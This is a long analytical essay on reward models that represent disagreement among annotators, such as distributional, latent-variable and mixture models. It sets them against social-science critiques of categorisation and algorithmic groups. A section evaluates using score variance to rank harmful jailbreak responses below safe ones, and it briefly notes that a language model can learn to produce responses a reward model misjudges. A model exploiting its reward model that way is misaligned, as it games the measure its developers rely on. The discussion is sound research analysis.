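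Neither version recovers the average in the grant example. The mean-and-variance model fits the 20 per cent who prefer to hear about the grant whenever the gap between the means is −0.84 times the combined standard deviation, √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²). A gap of −0.84 with a combined deviation of 1 fits as well as a gap of −8.4 with a deviation of 10. The model cannot fit that 20 per cent with the true gap of +1.2, because a bell curve with a positive mean implies that more than half of users would want to hear. With the true standard deviation of 4.4, it would imply 61 per cent. The categorical model can represent the actual population, with 80 per cent just below zero and 20 per cent far above it, but it fits equally well if it places the 20 per cent just above zero.

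DPL can still show that something is missing from a model's inputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. An option at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its average value is still its own number. An ordinary model's scores followed the Borda count. They dropped sharply at 0.8 because the divisive options win only about half their comparisons. DPL gave these options a visibly higher variance than the rest.

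### An experiment with two labelling rules

For a test on language, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a developer trains one model on both parts, the rule behind each choice is hidden context. In the original data, though, a model could infer the rule from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite rule. When GPT-3.5 applied the same rule as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs 63 per cent of the time.

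They measured the effect of hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

The numerator is how much the means vary across responses, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance within a response. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had a lower r² on the combined labels than on either set alone, which is good evidence that DPL can detect a conflict between two rules even when the labels don't record which rule produced them.

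The absolute values are harder to use. An r² of 0.53 came from conflicting rules in one version of DPL and from a single rule in the other, so a developer who had only the combined data would have no baseline for judging whether the figure was low. The experiment also tested a division between instructions rather than people, and the researchers had deliberately sharpened that division.

The researchers then asked whether the variance could help prevent jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also tried a cautious rule that ranks each response by the 0.01 quantile of its score distribution, a value near the bottom. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. Under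 this rule, a harmful response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.7, so it ranks below a safe one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores −0.2.

| Model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
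| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| DPL, mean and variance, low quantile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| DPL, categorical, low quantile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

When responses were ranked by mean score, both DPL models did worse than the ordinary model trained on the same labels. The improvement came entirely from ranking by the low quantile. With that rule, the mean-and-variance model made 38 harmful choices compared with the ordinary model's 47, a modest gain, and the categorical model made 25, a clearer one. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot with either rule. How much of the gain would remain after training is uncertain, because a language model can learn to produce responses that the reward model misjudges.

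This kind of caution suits jailbreaks, where one side of the disagreement concerns harm, but it does not generally protect minorities. In the grant example, the lowest scores for mentioning the grant come from the 80 per cent who lose 1. If omitting it scores 0 for everyone, a low quantile favours omitting it. Subtracting 10 from both of a low-income student's scores gives her 0 for hearing about the grant and −10 for not hearing about it. She still makes the same choice, but the worst outcome is now hers, so a low quantile favours mentioning the grant. A cautious rule may therefore protect either group, depending on which set of scores is assumed, and comparisons cannot show which set is right.

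### Separating the mean from the variance

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that pairwise choices do not uniquely determine the means and standard deviations in a Gaussian reward model. The model's predictions stay the same if a developer adds a constant to every mean, as with Bradley-Terry scores, or multiplies all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparing it with one from another model is pointless.

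This proof is a limited problem for DPL, because multiplying everything by the same number changes neither r², which is a ratio of variances, nor the order of the low quantiles. Sparse data are probably a bigger problem in practice. Each comparison provides one bit of evidence about two means and two standard deviations, so if few responses recur, separating the means from the standard deviations depends on how well the network generalises. When Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests but does not prove that the model had not separated a response's quality from how much people disagreed about it.

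DPL also simplifies by drawing the two responses' scores independently, even though the same annotator judges both and what attracts her to one may put her off the other. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a Gaussian model that allows for such correlations, and proves that recovering them requires annotators to choose the best of three responses rather than the better of two.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to supplement the comparisons with coarse grades for individual responses. Each response receives two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its value exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. In effect, this grades it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

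σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response passes the lower one with probability 0.84 and the higher one with probability 0.5, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first probability is 0.69 instead and the second is still 0.5, z₁ falls to 0.5, and the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation rises to 2. The two thresholds therefore determine the mean and standard deviation for each response. Fang and colleagues used this method to recover the known means and variances in a simulation.

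They also report better results with anchors on real preference data. They trained the models on MultiPref, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the ordinary Gaussian model chose the better response in 73.2 per cent of cases, and the versions with anchors did so in 78.4 to 82.1 per cent. Results were less consistent on a second test, PPE-P, where one anchored version scored 58.2 per cent and a Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3 per cent.

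These gains may not come from representing disagreement better. The preference datasets contained no suitable grades, so Fang and colleagues obtained them from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. The models without anchors in the main comparison didn't use these grades, and adding a stronger model's opinion of each response could improve accuracy by itself. Each response also got only one grade, based on an automated score, so a large σ may partly reflect how hard that score was to predict from the text. The method also allows human grades, which could provide the missing evidence, but most preference datasets lack them, so developers would have to collect them.

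Even human grades would identify the spread of values only if those values follow a bell curve. In the grant example, nobody's value lies between 0 and 5, so mentioning the grant would pass thresholds at 0 and 5 with the same probability, 0.2. Then z₁ equals z₂, and the formula for σ divides by zero.

### Distributions with several peaks

The grant example has two peaks, which a Gaussian model cannot reproduce. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, make this objection to DPL, though they describe only its mean-and-variance version. They also criticise DPRM, a separate model with discrete score levels, because the width of the levels limits its precision. The same limit would apply to DPL's categorical version, which has ten levels. Wang and colleagues instead propose using the technique behind many image generators. Given the prompt and response, a network starts from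 random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this with fresh noise produces many scores for the same response, which together can form a distribution of any shape. Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with repeated human judgements and report that responses on which people disagreed more tended to have more distinct peaks.

A more flexible distribution still does not show how strongly people feel. When the training data consist only of choices, Wang and colleagues set target scores for the chosen and rejected responses a fixed distance apart, symmetrically around zero. They set the distance to 1, so the chosen response gets +0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. A model that learned these targets perfectly would put 20 per cent of the scores for mentioning the grant at +0.5 and 80 per cent at −0.5. It would correctly show two camps, but the average would be −0.3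 instead of a gain, because the developer's setting, not the students' needs, determines the distance between the peaks.

### Variation in the strength of preferences

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) puts the distribution on the strength of preferences instead of the score of each response. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on recorded choices without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much training has raised its log-probability, and predicts that an annotator will choose the first of two responses with probability σ(βΔ). σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, Δ is the first response's score minus the second's, and β is a positive constant that sets how sharply the probability changes with Δ.

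MixDPO lets β vary between judgements and estimates its distribution while training the language model. The loss for a choice is −log E[σ(βΔ)], where E averages over the values of β. Suppose the gap Δ is 1, and β is 0.5 in half of judgements and 3 in the other half. The preferred response then wins 62 per cent of the time in the first half, 95 per cent in the second and 79 per cent overall. The idea comes from mixed logit models, which economists developed to allow for differences in how sensitive people are to features such as price.

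Because β is always positive, it cannot reverse a preference. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes how strongly annotators respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. In the grant example, it would treat a low-income student's choice to hear about the grant as a chance departure from the majority's ranking. The model also has only one distribution of β for the whole dataset, so it cannot show which responses are contested.

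MixDPO's results vary with the distribution it uses. Imai and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. With Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, DPO won 51.1 per cent of these comparisons, MixDPO with a log-normal distribution won 59.6 per cent, and MixDPO with a gamma distribution won 62.3 per cent. With a small Llama model, the gains over DPO were under three percentage points. On Anthropic's HH data, the log-normal version did slightly better than DPO, but the gamma version did worse, winning 58.2 per cent against DPO's 69.3 with Pythia and 54.9 per cent against 71.6 with Llama.

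Those losses also weaken the paper's claim that the estimated variance of β measures how varied a dataset's preferences are. During training with the gamma version, the variance fell quickly on the HH data and more slowly on PRISM, whose annotators are more diverse. That difference is expected if the claim is true, but the models that produced the low variance on HH performed badly on that data.

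Imai and colleagues also report that on PRISM, MixDPO with Pythia favored the responses people had chosen by a larger margin across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. They trained the model without these labels but needed them for this check. A larger margin means more confidence in the recorded choices, which is desirable where a group agrees but is little evidence of whether the model represents disagreement within it.

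### Disagreement without a record of who disagrees

A distributional model comes closer to the anticategorical ideal than a mixture of types does. It does not assign people to groups, and the developer does not have to choose how many types there are. DPL can also learn from anonymous comparisons, so it does not need a history of each annotator's choices or a survey of new users, and it does not build a profile of anyone.

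A distributional model does not show the developer who disagrees, or even whether the disagreement is between people. DPL treats both passing errors and lasting convictions as hidden context, so a response that everyone finds hard to judge can have the same variance as one that divides two communities. Separate distributions for two contested responses also do not show whether the same people object to both. VPL can adjust its scores to each person based on what it infers about them, whereas a distributional model gives every user the same scores.

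Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read high-variance responses and look for the cause. A developer of the college-admissions chatbot could then notice that the grant matters to low-income students and have the chatbot ask about family income before deciding whether to mention it. The developer would find the right response through its variance, but would have to identify low-income students as the relevant category without the model's help.

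## The case that these models avoid imposing categories

Demographic conditioning requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter. Designers of latent-variable models often object to this for reasons similar to those anticategorical scholars give against social categories: whoever defines the categories has too much power, the categories are too rigid, and people within the same category differ. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument from political philosophy, that people can choose their values but cannot choose many of their demographic traits. These arguments support some designs more than others.

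### Groups that come from people's choices

Chen and colleagues describe most earlier attempts to handle diverse preferences as top-down, meaning that the designer decides how many dimensions matter and what they are, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then collects data on each. Chen and colleagues want PAL to work "from the ground up". Bose and colleagues make the same complaint about methods that begin with demographics, personality traits or writing styles.

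The advantage is clearest when the designer is wrong about what divides people. Suppose she expects them to disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, so she collects ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. If they actually disagree about whether the chatbot should offer an opinion or only set out the arguments, those ratings may not show it. The annotators' choices between responses might, and a latent-variable model could then group people by that difference even though nobody thought to ask about it. This works whether the model assigns people to discrete types or gives them continuous positions. A distributional model would only show that people disagree about the opinionated responses.

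The designer still has a good deal of influence. Chen and colleagues object to designers choosing both "the number and axes" of disagreement, but PAL removes only the choice of axes. The developer still sets the number of prototypes and writes the annotators' instructions. Chen and colleagues point out that annotators who follow a strict rubric report the rubric's criteria and not their own preferences. A model trained on their choices will then indirectly recover the designer's categories. Distributional models have the same problem, since the conflict that Siththaranjan and colleagues detected was between two labelling rules, not between annotators. The argument therefore holds only as far as annotators were free to choose by their own standards.

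### Partial and revisable membership

Official categories can be slow to change. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) traces how the United States census has classified people of mixed ancestry. The 1890 census had a "quadroon" category for people with "one-fourth black blood". By 1930 the census had dropped all such categories and followed the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Black. People could not mark more than one race until 2000, and even then they could not say how much of each applied to them.

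A latent variable can place someone between groups and shift her position after every choice she makes. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this flexibility matters because people's preferences change. A novice who becomes an expert wants less background explanation, and the same person may want speculation when exploring a topic and certainty when making a decision. Developers can update a numerical representation of a user as her preferences change, whereas a field for gender or country would stay the same.

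Discrete mixtures have only part of this flexibility, since they cannot represent a person who falls between types. They can revise their estimate of her type, but old choices slow the revision. In the earlier example, the concise type picks the concise answer nine times in ten and the detailed type picks it three times in ten. After ten concise choices, the model is almost certain that an annotator is the concise type. If her taste then changes and she picks the detailed answer every time, the model's probability that she is the concise type is still 0.78 after five such choices and falls to 0.33 only after the sixth. A developer could speed this up by giving older choices less weight.

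Some researchers also treat sharp boundaries as a sign of success. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) presents PREC, a method that alternates between reassigning users to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward model. Its evaluation scores clusters higher when they are compact and well separated, so a person whose tastes fall between two clusters lowers the score.

PAL and LoRe allow mixed tastes, but partial membership is not enough to get rid of a category. When the census classified people as "quadroons", meaning one-quarter Black, it still assumed racial categories. Giving an annotator a weight of 0.25 on a prototype assumes the prototype in much the same way. The important difference is that an annotator can change her weight by choosing differently, which nobody could do with their recorded ancestry.

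Even so, PAL limits how far she can move. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it will not generalise to people outside the convex hull of its prototypes, the region that weighted averages of them can reach. In the earlier example, the prototypes lay at 0 and 4 on a line from terse to detailed. Someone who wanted answers at 6 could get no closer than 4, however many choices she made. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this to future work. VPL avoids this limit because it has no prototypes, so the argument from partial membership is strongest for continuous vectors. The argument does not apply to distributional models, because they have no membership to revise.

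### Disagreement among people who share a label

Wu and Bodhwani note that meaningful differences can persist even among people with similar demographic backgrounds. A latent-variable model allows for this because it places people by their choices alone. Demographics can still matter under this approach. Chen and colleagues expect some shared preferences to arise "owing to demographics", education or culture, but they don't assume such agreement before looking at the choices.

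A model with discrete types, though, still treats differences within a type as random, just as demographic conditioning does with differences among women. Sorensen and colleagues say that neither grouping people by demographics nor grouping them by similar annotations accounts for disagreement within a group.

Their experiments give some idea of how much is lost by doing this. They had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model predicted the person's remaining ratings from the profile. The researchers measured the information in a profile by how much it reduced the prediction error, compared with knowing nothing about the person. To form groups, they took 100 profiles and searched for the few that gave the lowest total error when each person was assigned to exactly one.

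On DICES, a dataset of judgements about toxic conversations, two profiles preserved 60 per cent of the information that the second model could get from people's own past ratings. On OpinionQA, which contains answers to an American opinion survey, two profiles preserved 51 per cent. On both datasets, assigning people to one of eight profiles worked about as well as writing a separate profile for each person. On a dataset of hate-speech judgements, the groups preserved a much smaller share. Sorensen and colleagues say that people's views on hate speech may be harder to categorise, or that the search may have missed the best groups.

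Continuous vectors avoid the problem more fully, since a model treats two people identically only if it gives them the same coordinates. Distributional models go further and assume no agreement among any set of people. They therefore don't attribute most women's opinion to a woman who disagrees with it, but they also don't give her a response suited to her own opinion.

### Chosen values and unchosen traits

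The argument from choice draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. Sorensen and colleagues observe that nobody chooses the country they are born in or the economic opportunities they grow up with. People can at least partly choose their values, though unchosen circumstances influence these too. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be more justifiable to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by groups they never chose to join. Gârbacea likewise defends personalisation as a way to respect people's autonomy to define their own values.

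The argument depends heavily on people endorsing the values in question. Choosing one response over another is weak evidence of endorsement, since someone can pick a flattering answer and still think that chatbots shouldn't flatter. Sorensen and colleagues concede that several values could explain the same ratings, and that the model may pick among them arbitrarily. They propose letting people edit their profiles or write their own, and leave for future work the question of whether people feel well represented.

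This condition reverses the usual ranking of the designs. A continuous vector is the most flexible representation of a person, but she cannot endorse a list of numbers whose meaning nobody has stated. She could accept or reject a description such as "High tolerance for offensive language", which describes one of the two groups that Sorensen and colleagues found in DICES. The argument from chosen values thus gives most support to profiles written in words, some to discrete types with descriptions, and very little to VPL or PAL as originally built.

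The distinction between chosen and unchosen traits also doesn't match the distinction between values and demographics. Surveys record religion and political affiliation as demographics, yet people convert and change parties. Preferences often reflect circumstances. In the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot, a low-income student chooses to hear about the Pell Grant because her family has little money. A model that records this as a liking for financial aid information makes an unchosen disadvantage look like a taste. A luck egalitarian would want to compensate for that disadvantage, and so would need to know about it. Luck egalitarians also tend to object less when people are worse off through their own choices. On this view, if unusual values are chosen, people who hold them have a weaker claim to be served as well as everyone else, which is hardly what advocates of these models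 intend.

Sorensen and colleagues say that developers may still need demographic data to check for disparities between groups, so their case for values concerns how a system should represent a person, not what its developer should measure.

### Detecting segregation without racial labels

Benthall and Haynes tried to avoid fixed categories in measurement as well. They wrote about systems that allocate resources or predict behaviour, such as COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Critics disputed ProPublica's analysis, but Benthall and Haynes took the case as an example of a general dilemma. They argued that a system that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality in its data, while one that corrects for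 race must rely on racial labels, which they regard as inherently unequal, and so helps to entrench them.

One proposed solution is to infer "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation. The developer describes each person by features related to physical appearance, class and national origin, then adds up these features for the residents of each neighbourhood. Principal component analysis finds the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods. The developer scores each person on that combination and uses a threshold to divide people into groups. She can then apply an ordinary fairness rule to the groups, such as requiring a lender to approve loans at the same rate in each. A second version replaces neighbourhoods with pairs of people connected in a social network.

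Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods of equal size, where dark-skinned people make up 90, 80, 20 and 10 per cent of residents, and left-handed people make up 10 per cent in each. The main component computed from these shares reflects skin colour alone, because handedness does not differ between neighbourhoods. If the city later became fully integrated, the component would no longer reflect skin colour either. Benthall and Haynes value this ability to adapt. Their method would not impose American categories on another country, and it might reveal forms of segregation that no official category covers. But they never implemented or tested it, and they acknowledge that the components might not match recognisable racial categories, in which case critics could say that the method fails to address racial inequality.

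Like the developers of preference models, Benthall and Haynes are suspicious of official labels and use unsupervised learning to replace them, but for a quite different purpose. They want to detect a social structure, which can harm people whatever their tastes. If residents of two segregated neighbourhoods liked the same chatbot answers, a preference model would put them in one type and miss the segregation. Benthall and Haynes's method also needs personal data that preference models leave out, including details of appearance that a developer might take from photographs. It then sorts everyone into discrete groups to compare outcomes. In McCall's terms, Benthall and Haynes start from an anticategorical distrust of racial categories but use their own groups intercategorically, as provisional tools for measuring inequality.

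Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree that fairness researchers have reified race by using racial statistics without examining them, but they hesitate to adopt this solution. They argue that race is a social construction that still has power over people's lives, so replacing it with inferred groups when measuring inequality sidesteps the problem. Groups based on where people live may also make little sense in a study of courts, schools or employers. They also expect people to interpret race-like groups as race, as customers of genetic-testing companies already do with their ancestry results despite geneticists' warnings.

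The objection about measurement applies to a preference model only if its developer uses learned types in place of demographic groups when checking for unequal treatment. It does not apply if she uses them to choose between a brief and a detailed answer. Misinterpretation is harder to avoid. If most people in a learned type turn out to be conservative, for example, a developer may start calling them "the conservatives", adding a label to a group that the model formed without one. This can also happen with continuous vectors, because a developer can cluster them after training, as some of the methods compared in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* do. A distributional model does not sort people into groups that a developer could name.

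## The case that these models create new categories

Developers can avoid social categories in three ways. They can leave out existing social labels, such as gender or nationality, they can avoid sorting people into groups at all, or they can ask how groups came to be drawn as they are, who drew them and who benefits. Models with discrete types or prototypes leave out the existing labels but form new groups. Distributional models use neither labels nor groups. VPL falls between the two, because developers can cluster its individual positions afterwards. None of these models involves investigating how groups come about, which is the main concern of the anticategorical writers McCall describes.

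Historians challenge the idea that a category has a complete and settled list of groups by tracing where a classification came from, literary scholars by deconstruction, and anthropologists by new forms of ethnography. Asking what distinguishes men from women, for example, led scholars to describe further genders and as many as five sexes. McCall remarks that such groups are newly named, and perhaps also newly created. A developer can also get new groups by raising the number of types from five to ten, but the training does not explain why annotators divide as they do. To find out, she would have to look into who recruited the annotators, what instructions they had and which responses they could choose between.

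Some anticategorical writers also reject the idea that each person has a single identity. McCall quotes the theorist Diana Fuss, who locates difference within identities and complains that theories of "multiple identities" still treat identity as a unity. The same complaint applies to PAL and LoRe. An annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has mixed tastes, but those fixed weights have to account for all her choices. DPL is closer to Fuss's view because it allows one person's judgements to conflict, although it can't distinguish this from a conflict between two people.

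These writers expect new classifications to bring new relations of power, so they would not trust a learned type just because it replaces an old label. Their expectation is too general to establish how much power a learned type gives, or to whom. Critics of commercial algorithms have been more specific.

### Categories defined by patterns in data

In *A New Algorithmic Identity*, the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold (2011) studied marketing and web-analytics companies whose software infers people's identities from the sites they visit. Cheney-Lippold argues that when the software infers someone's gender, class or race, it also defines what these categories mean. For example, if the software labels anyone "male" who browses as earlier "male" users did, then being male, for the company's purposes, means browsing that way. The category changes when the pattern changes, and advertisers treat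 a woman as a man if her browsing fits the pattern.

A learned type works in the same way, except that it isn't named after an existing social category. Type 2 consists of the people whose choices the second reward function predicts best. When the developer refits the model on new data, the reward function and the membership can both change without anyone deciding that they should. Advocates could see the lack of a familiar name as an advantage, because software that infers a woman's gender from her browsing can be wrong about her, while "type 2" describes only her choices. But she also has less basis for disputing the label, since she can't show that she is not a type 2 in the way she can show an advertiser that she is not a man.

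A post on The Society Pages, a sociology website, draws on Cheney-Lippold to argue that algorithmic identities serve the interests of the state and capitalism, so they do not free people from what is oppressive about social identities and often work together with them. Cheney-Lippold's later book *We Are Data* similarly argues that companies and government agencies decide what people's data mean, and that people have little control over the result. This criticism does not apply to every preference model. A type inferred from someone's choices between answers, and used only to give her answers she likes, may serve her well. Her choices are also more direct evidence than browsing data, because they are about what the system then provides. The criticism becomes much stronger if a company also uses the type to decide which advertisements she sees.

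### Borrowing preferences from similar people

Wendy Chun, who studies digital media, objects to how such systems fill gaps in their data about a person. In an interview, *Polarization as the Technological Goal* (Chun and Solomun, 2023), she points out that most platforms have too little data on any one user to personalise from that user's own actions, so they rely instead on the actions of people classed as similar. Chun traces this to homophily, the principle that similarity breeds connection, and argues that it makes segregation the default.

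Latent-variable models fill gaps in much the same way. In the earlier example, a model gave a 96 per cent probability that someone who had picked three concise answers belonged to the concise type. Suppose that people of that type also choose answers without safety warnings 80 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the detailed type. The model then gives a probability of 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.3, or 0.78, that she would prefer no warnings, although nobody has asked her about them. If she does want them, she is in the same position as the 40 per cent of women whose preferences a model conditioned on gender would override. The type has become a stereotype, but a developer would have trouble noticing it because there is no existing prejudice about people who like short answers.

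Without data from other people, a system would have to ask each user about length, warnings, tone and every other preference before it could adapt to her. Developers can tie one preference less tightly to another by using more user types, or continuous positions instead of types, but any model that learns a person's tastes from a few choices must infer the rest from other people's choices.

In the interview with Solomun, Chun gives a history of homophily that also bears on the hope of grouping people by values instead of demographics. The term comes from a mid-twentieth-century study of two American housing projects. One of them, code-named Hilltown, was in Pittsburgh and had Black and white residents. The researchers found that Hilltown's residents did not generally choose friends like themselves, except in gender and race, and tried to explain the exception by shared values. They sorted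 white residents by their views on whether Black and white people should live in the same projects and whether they got along in Hilltown. "Liberals" approved of mixed projects and said that people got along, "illiberals" disagreed on both points, and "ambivalents" opposed mixed projects but admitted that people got along. Liberals had other liberals as close friends 43 per cent more often than expected, and illiberals had other illiberals 30 per cent more often, though Chun says the second figure rested on fewer than fifteen friendships.

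The researchers left Black residents out of this analysis because too few of them were illiberal or ambivalent. They therefore defined the types by people's values but used race to decide whose values to include. Preference datasets can have a similar flaw if recruiters exclude people before any model is fitted to their choices, as with the Reddit summaries. However, the Hilltown researchers chose to exclude people, and clustering does not require this. A mixture model also makes a weaker assumption than homophily does. It assumes that people who agreed on some comparisons are likely to agree on others, but not that they want one another's company.

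Chun also says that clusters of interest often overlap with legally protected categories. Her example in the interview is a claim that liking the hip-hop group Wu-Tang Clan reveals that someone is a straight man, which is weak evidence for a general rule. But if such overlaps are common, leaving out the labels does not keep race or gender out of the model. In *Discriminating Data*, Chun (2021) calls the belief that one can fight oppression by ignoring difference "hopeful ignorance" and argues that it perpetuates discrimination.

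### Groups that discrimination law does not protect

A learned type can also disadvantage people without overlapping with any protected category. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter uses the term "algorithmic groups" for groups that AI systems create or use but that discrimination law does not cover. Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners, video gamers or "sad teens". Others depend on mouse movements or the pixels of a picture, or have boundaries that nobody can describe. A type described as "prefers concise answers" would be easy to understand, while a cluster of VPL's vectors would be a group that nobody can describe.

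Under European Union law, Wachter explains, a member of such a group can normally succeed only by linking it to a protected ground such as sex, ethnicity or age. The European Court of Justice has been reluctant to add grounds, and it declined to treat obesity or chronic sickness as grounds in their own right. In *Parris*, the claimant's pension scheme would pay his civil partner a survivor's pension only if they had formed their partnership before he was 60, but civil partnerships were not legal at that time. He argued that the rule discriminated against him through his age and sexual orientation together. The court held that two protected grounds do not combine to make a new one. Since the law does not recognise a combination of two familiar categories, which is the central concern of intersectionality, it is unlikely to recognise a cluster in a vector space.

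To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant must show that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a chatbot serves one type badly, and the type consists of 500 women and 500 men in a population with equal numbers of each. Women fare no worse than men, so none of the 1,000 has a claim based on sex. Wachter warns that such mixed groups can also conceal a disadvantage to women or another protected group. People often do not know that they belong to an algorithmic group, so nothing prompts them to complain.

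Wachter does not think the solution is simply to add learned groups to the list of protected groups, because most have no history of oppression and no shared social identity. She argues for protecting them because people have little control over whether they belong. The law is wary of decisions based on traits such as age because people cannot change them, and Wachter argues that algorithmic groups can be just as fixed in practice, which she calls artificial immutability. People may not know the criteria for membership, or may know them only vaguely. The criteria may keep changing, or depend on behaviour people do not consciously control, such as eye movements. There may also be no ordinary concept for what the group has in common.

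Most of this applies to a vector or an unexplained type. The exception is involuntary behaviour, because users pick the better of two responses deliberately. Even that would apply if a developer inferred types from scrolling or typing speed. The argument weakens one of the main defences of latent-variable models, that a person can change her weights by choosing differently. The user who lost her safety warnings because she liked short answers could get them back by picking long ones, but she would have to know that the two were connected, and she would then get longer answers than she wants. She can easily correct the system only when it is wrong about something she can see and choose directly, such as length.

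Wachter is writing mainly about loans, jobs, insurance and university places, as when Dutch insurers charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters in the address. Getting a long answer instead of a short one is trivial in comparison, but the harm depends on the topic, and a student whose type is not told about the Pell Grant could lose money for university. Wachter also acknowledges that many scholars see no discrimination in arbitrary criteria, and that some might consider them fairer because they ignore protected groups. That view is close to the case for leaving demographic labels out of reward models. She objects that people still lose control over their lives when a system excludes them for no reason they can understand.

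### Whether a type can change the people in it

Classifications may also change the people they describe. In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect. Around 1970, a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists came to expect this. By 1991, there was a bar for people with the diagnosis. Hacking claims that in 1955 nobody experienced life as a "multiple" or dealt with family and employers as one, and that by 1985 people did. He leaves aside whether the illness was real.

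In that case, patients heard about the diagnosis from therapists, support organisations and television talk shows. People do not hear about their learned type, read about how its members behave or meet other members, so it cannot change how they see themselves. Hacking observes that people whom experts have classified often try to take control of the classification, as gay people did after doctors had treated homosexuality as an illness. People who have never heard of their type cannot do this. Categories such as "woman" have excluded people, as anticategorical writers say, but they have also enabled people to organise. An unnamed type can still exclude people, but they cannot organise around it.

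A classification can affect people who know nothing about it through the way institutions treat them. Hacking mentions a view different from his own, that treatments, not ideas, change people. He also notes that school systems use criteria to decide which children need special services, and that these criteria then help define what counts as autism. A child can receive those services without reading the criteria. A chatbot that adapts to a user's type also treats her according to a classification, and the answers she gets used to may influence what she chooses next.

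The concise and detailed types, with their rates of 90 and 30 per cent, show how this could happen. Suppose some users have the same tastes and pick the concise answer 60 per cent of the time, midway between the two types. After three comparisons, 22 per cent of them will by chance have picked it every time, and the model will assign a high probability to their being the concise type. Another 35 per cent will by chance have picked it once or not at all, and the model will assign a probability of at least 94 per cent to their being the detailed type.

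Now suppose the chatbot gives concise answers 90 per cent of the time to users it classifies as concise and 30 per cent of the time to those it classifies as detailed, and that each week the rate at which a user picks concise answers moves a tenth of the way towards the rate at which she receives them. After ten weeks, users in the concise type pick the concise answer about 80 per cent of the time, and those in the detailed type about 40 per cent. The error in the model's predictions has fallen from 30 points to about 10 for both groups. A developer who tracked accuracy would think that the model had improved, when in fact the users had become more like their types.

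This depends entirely on the assumption that exposure changes taste. If the weekly shift is zero, everyone stays at 60 per cent. Even then, a type can appear more stable than it is. If the chatbot shows only concise answers to the concise type, those users cannot reveal that they would sometimes prefer detail, so the model gets no evidence against its initial estimate. Developers can prevent this fairly easily by occasionally offering the other kind of answer. A distributional model gives everyone the same scores, so it causes neither kind of division, although it could still shift everyone's tastes in one direction.

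There is little direct evidence on whether the first kind of feedback happens. The main tests of PAL, LoRe and VPL could not have detected it, because they measured predictions of recorded choices or used simulated annotators, who follow a fixed rule whatever answers they see. In the interview with Solomun, Chun cites the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who testified that users' feeds became more toxic after the company filled them with posts from friends and family. This suggests that changing what people see can change how they behave, but the evidence comes from one platform and does not involve inferred types. Hacking's cases show larger changes, but only in people who knew their diagnosis. A better test would show each user answers meant for a randomly chosen type, then later ask all users to judge the same responses. If their choices differed according to the assigned type, the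 answers must have caused the difference.

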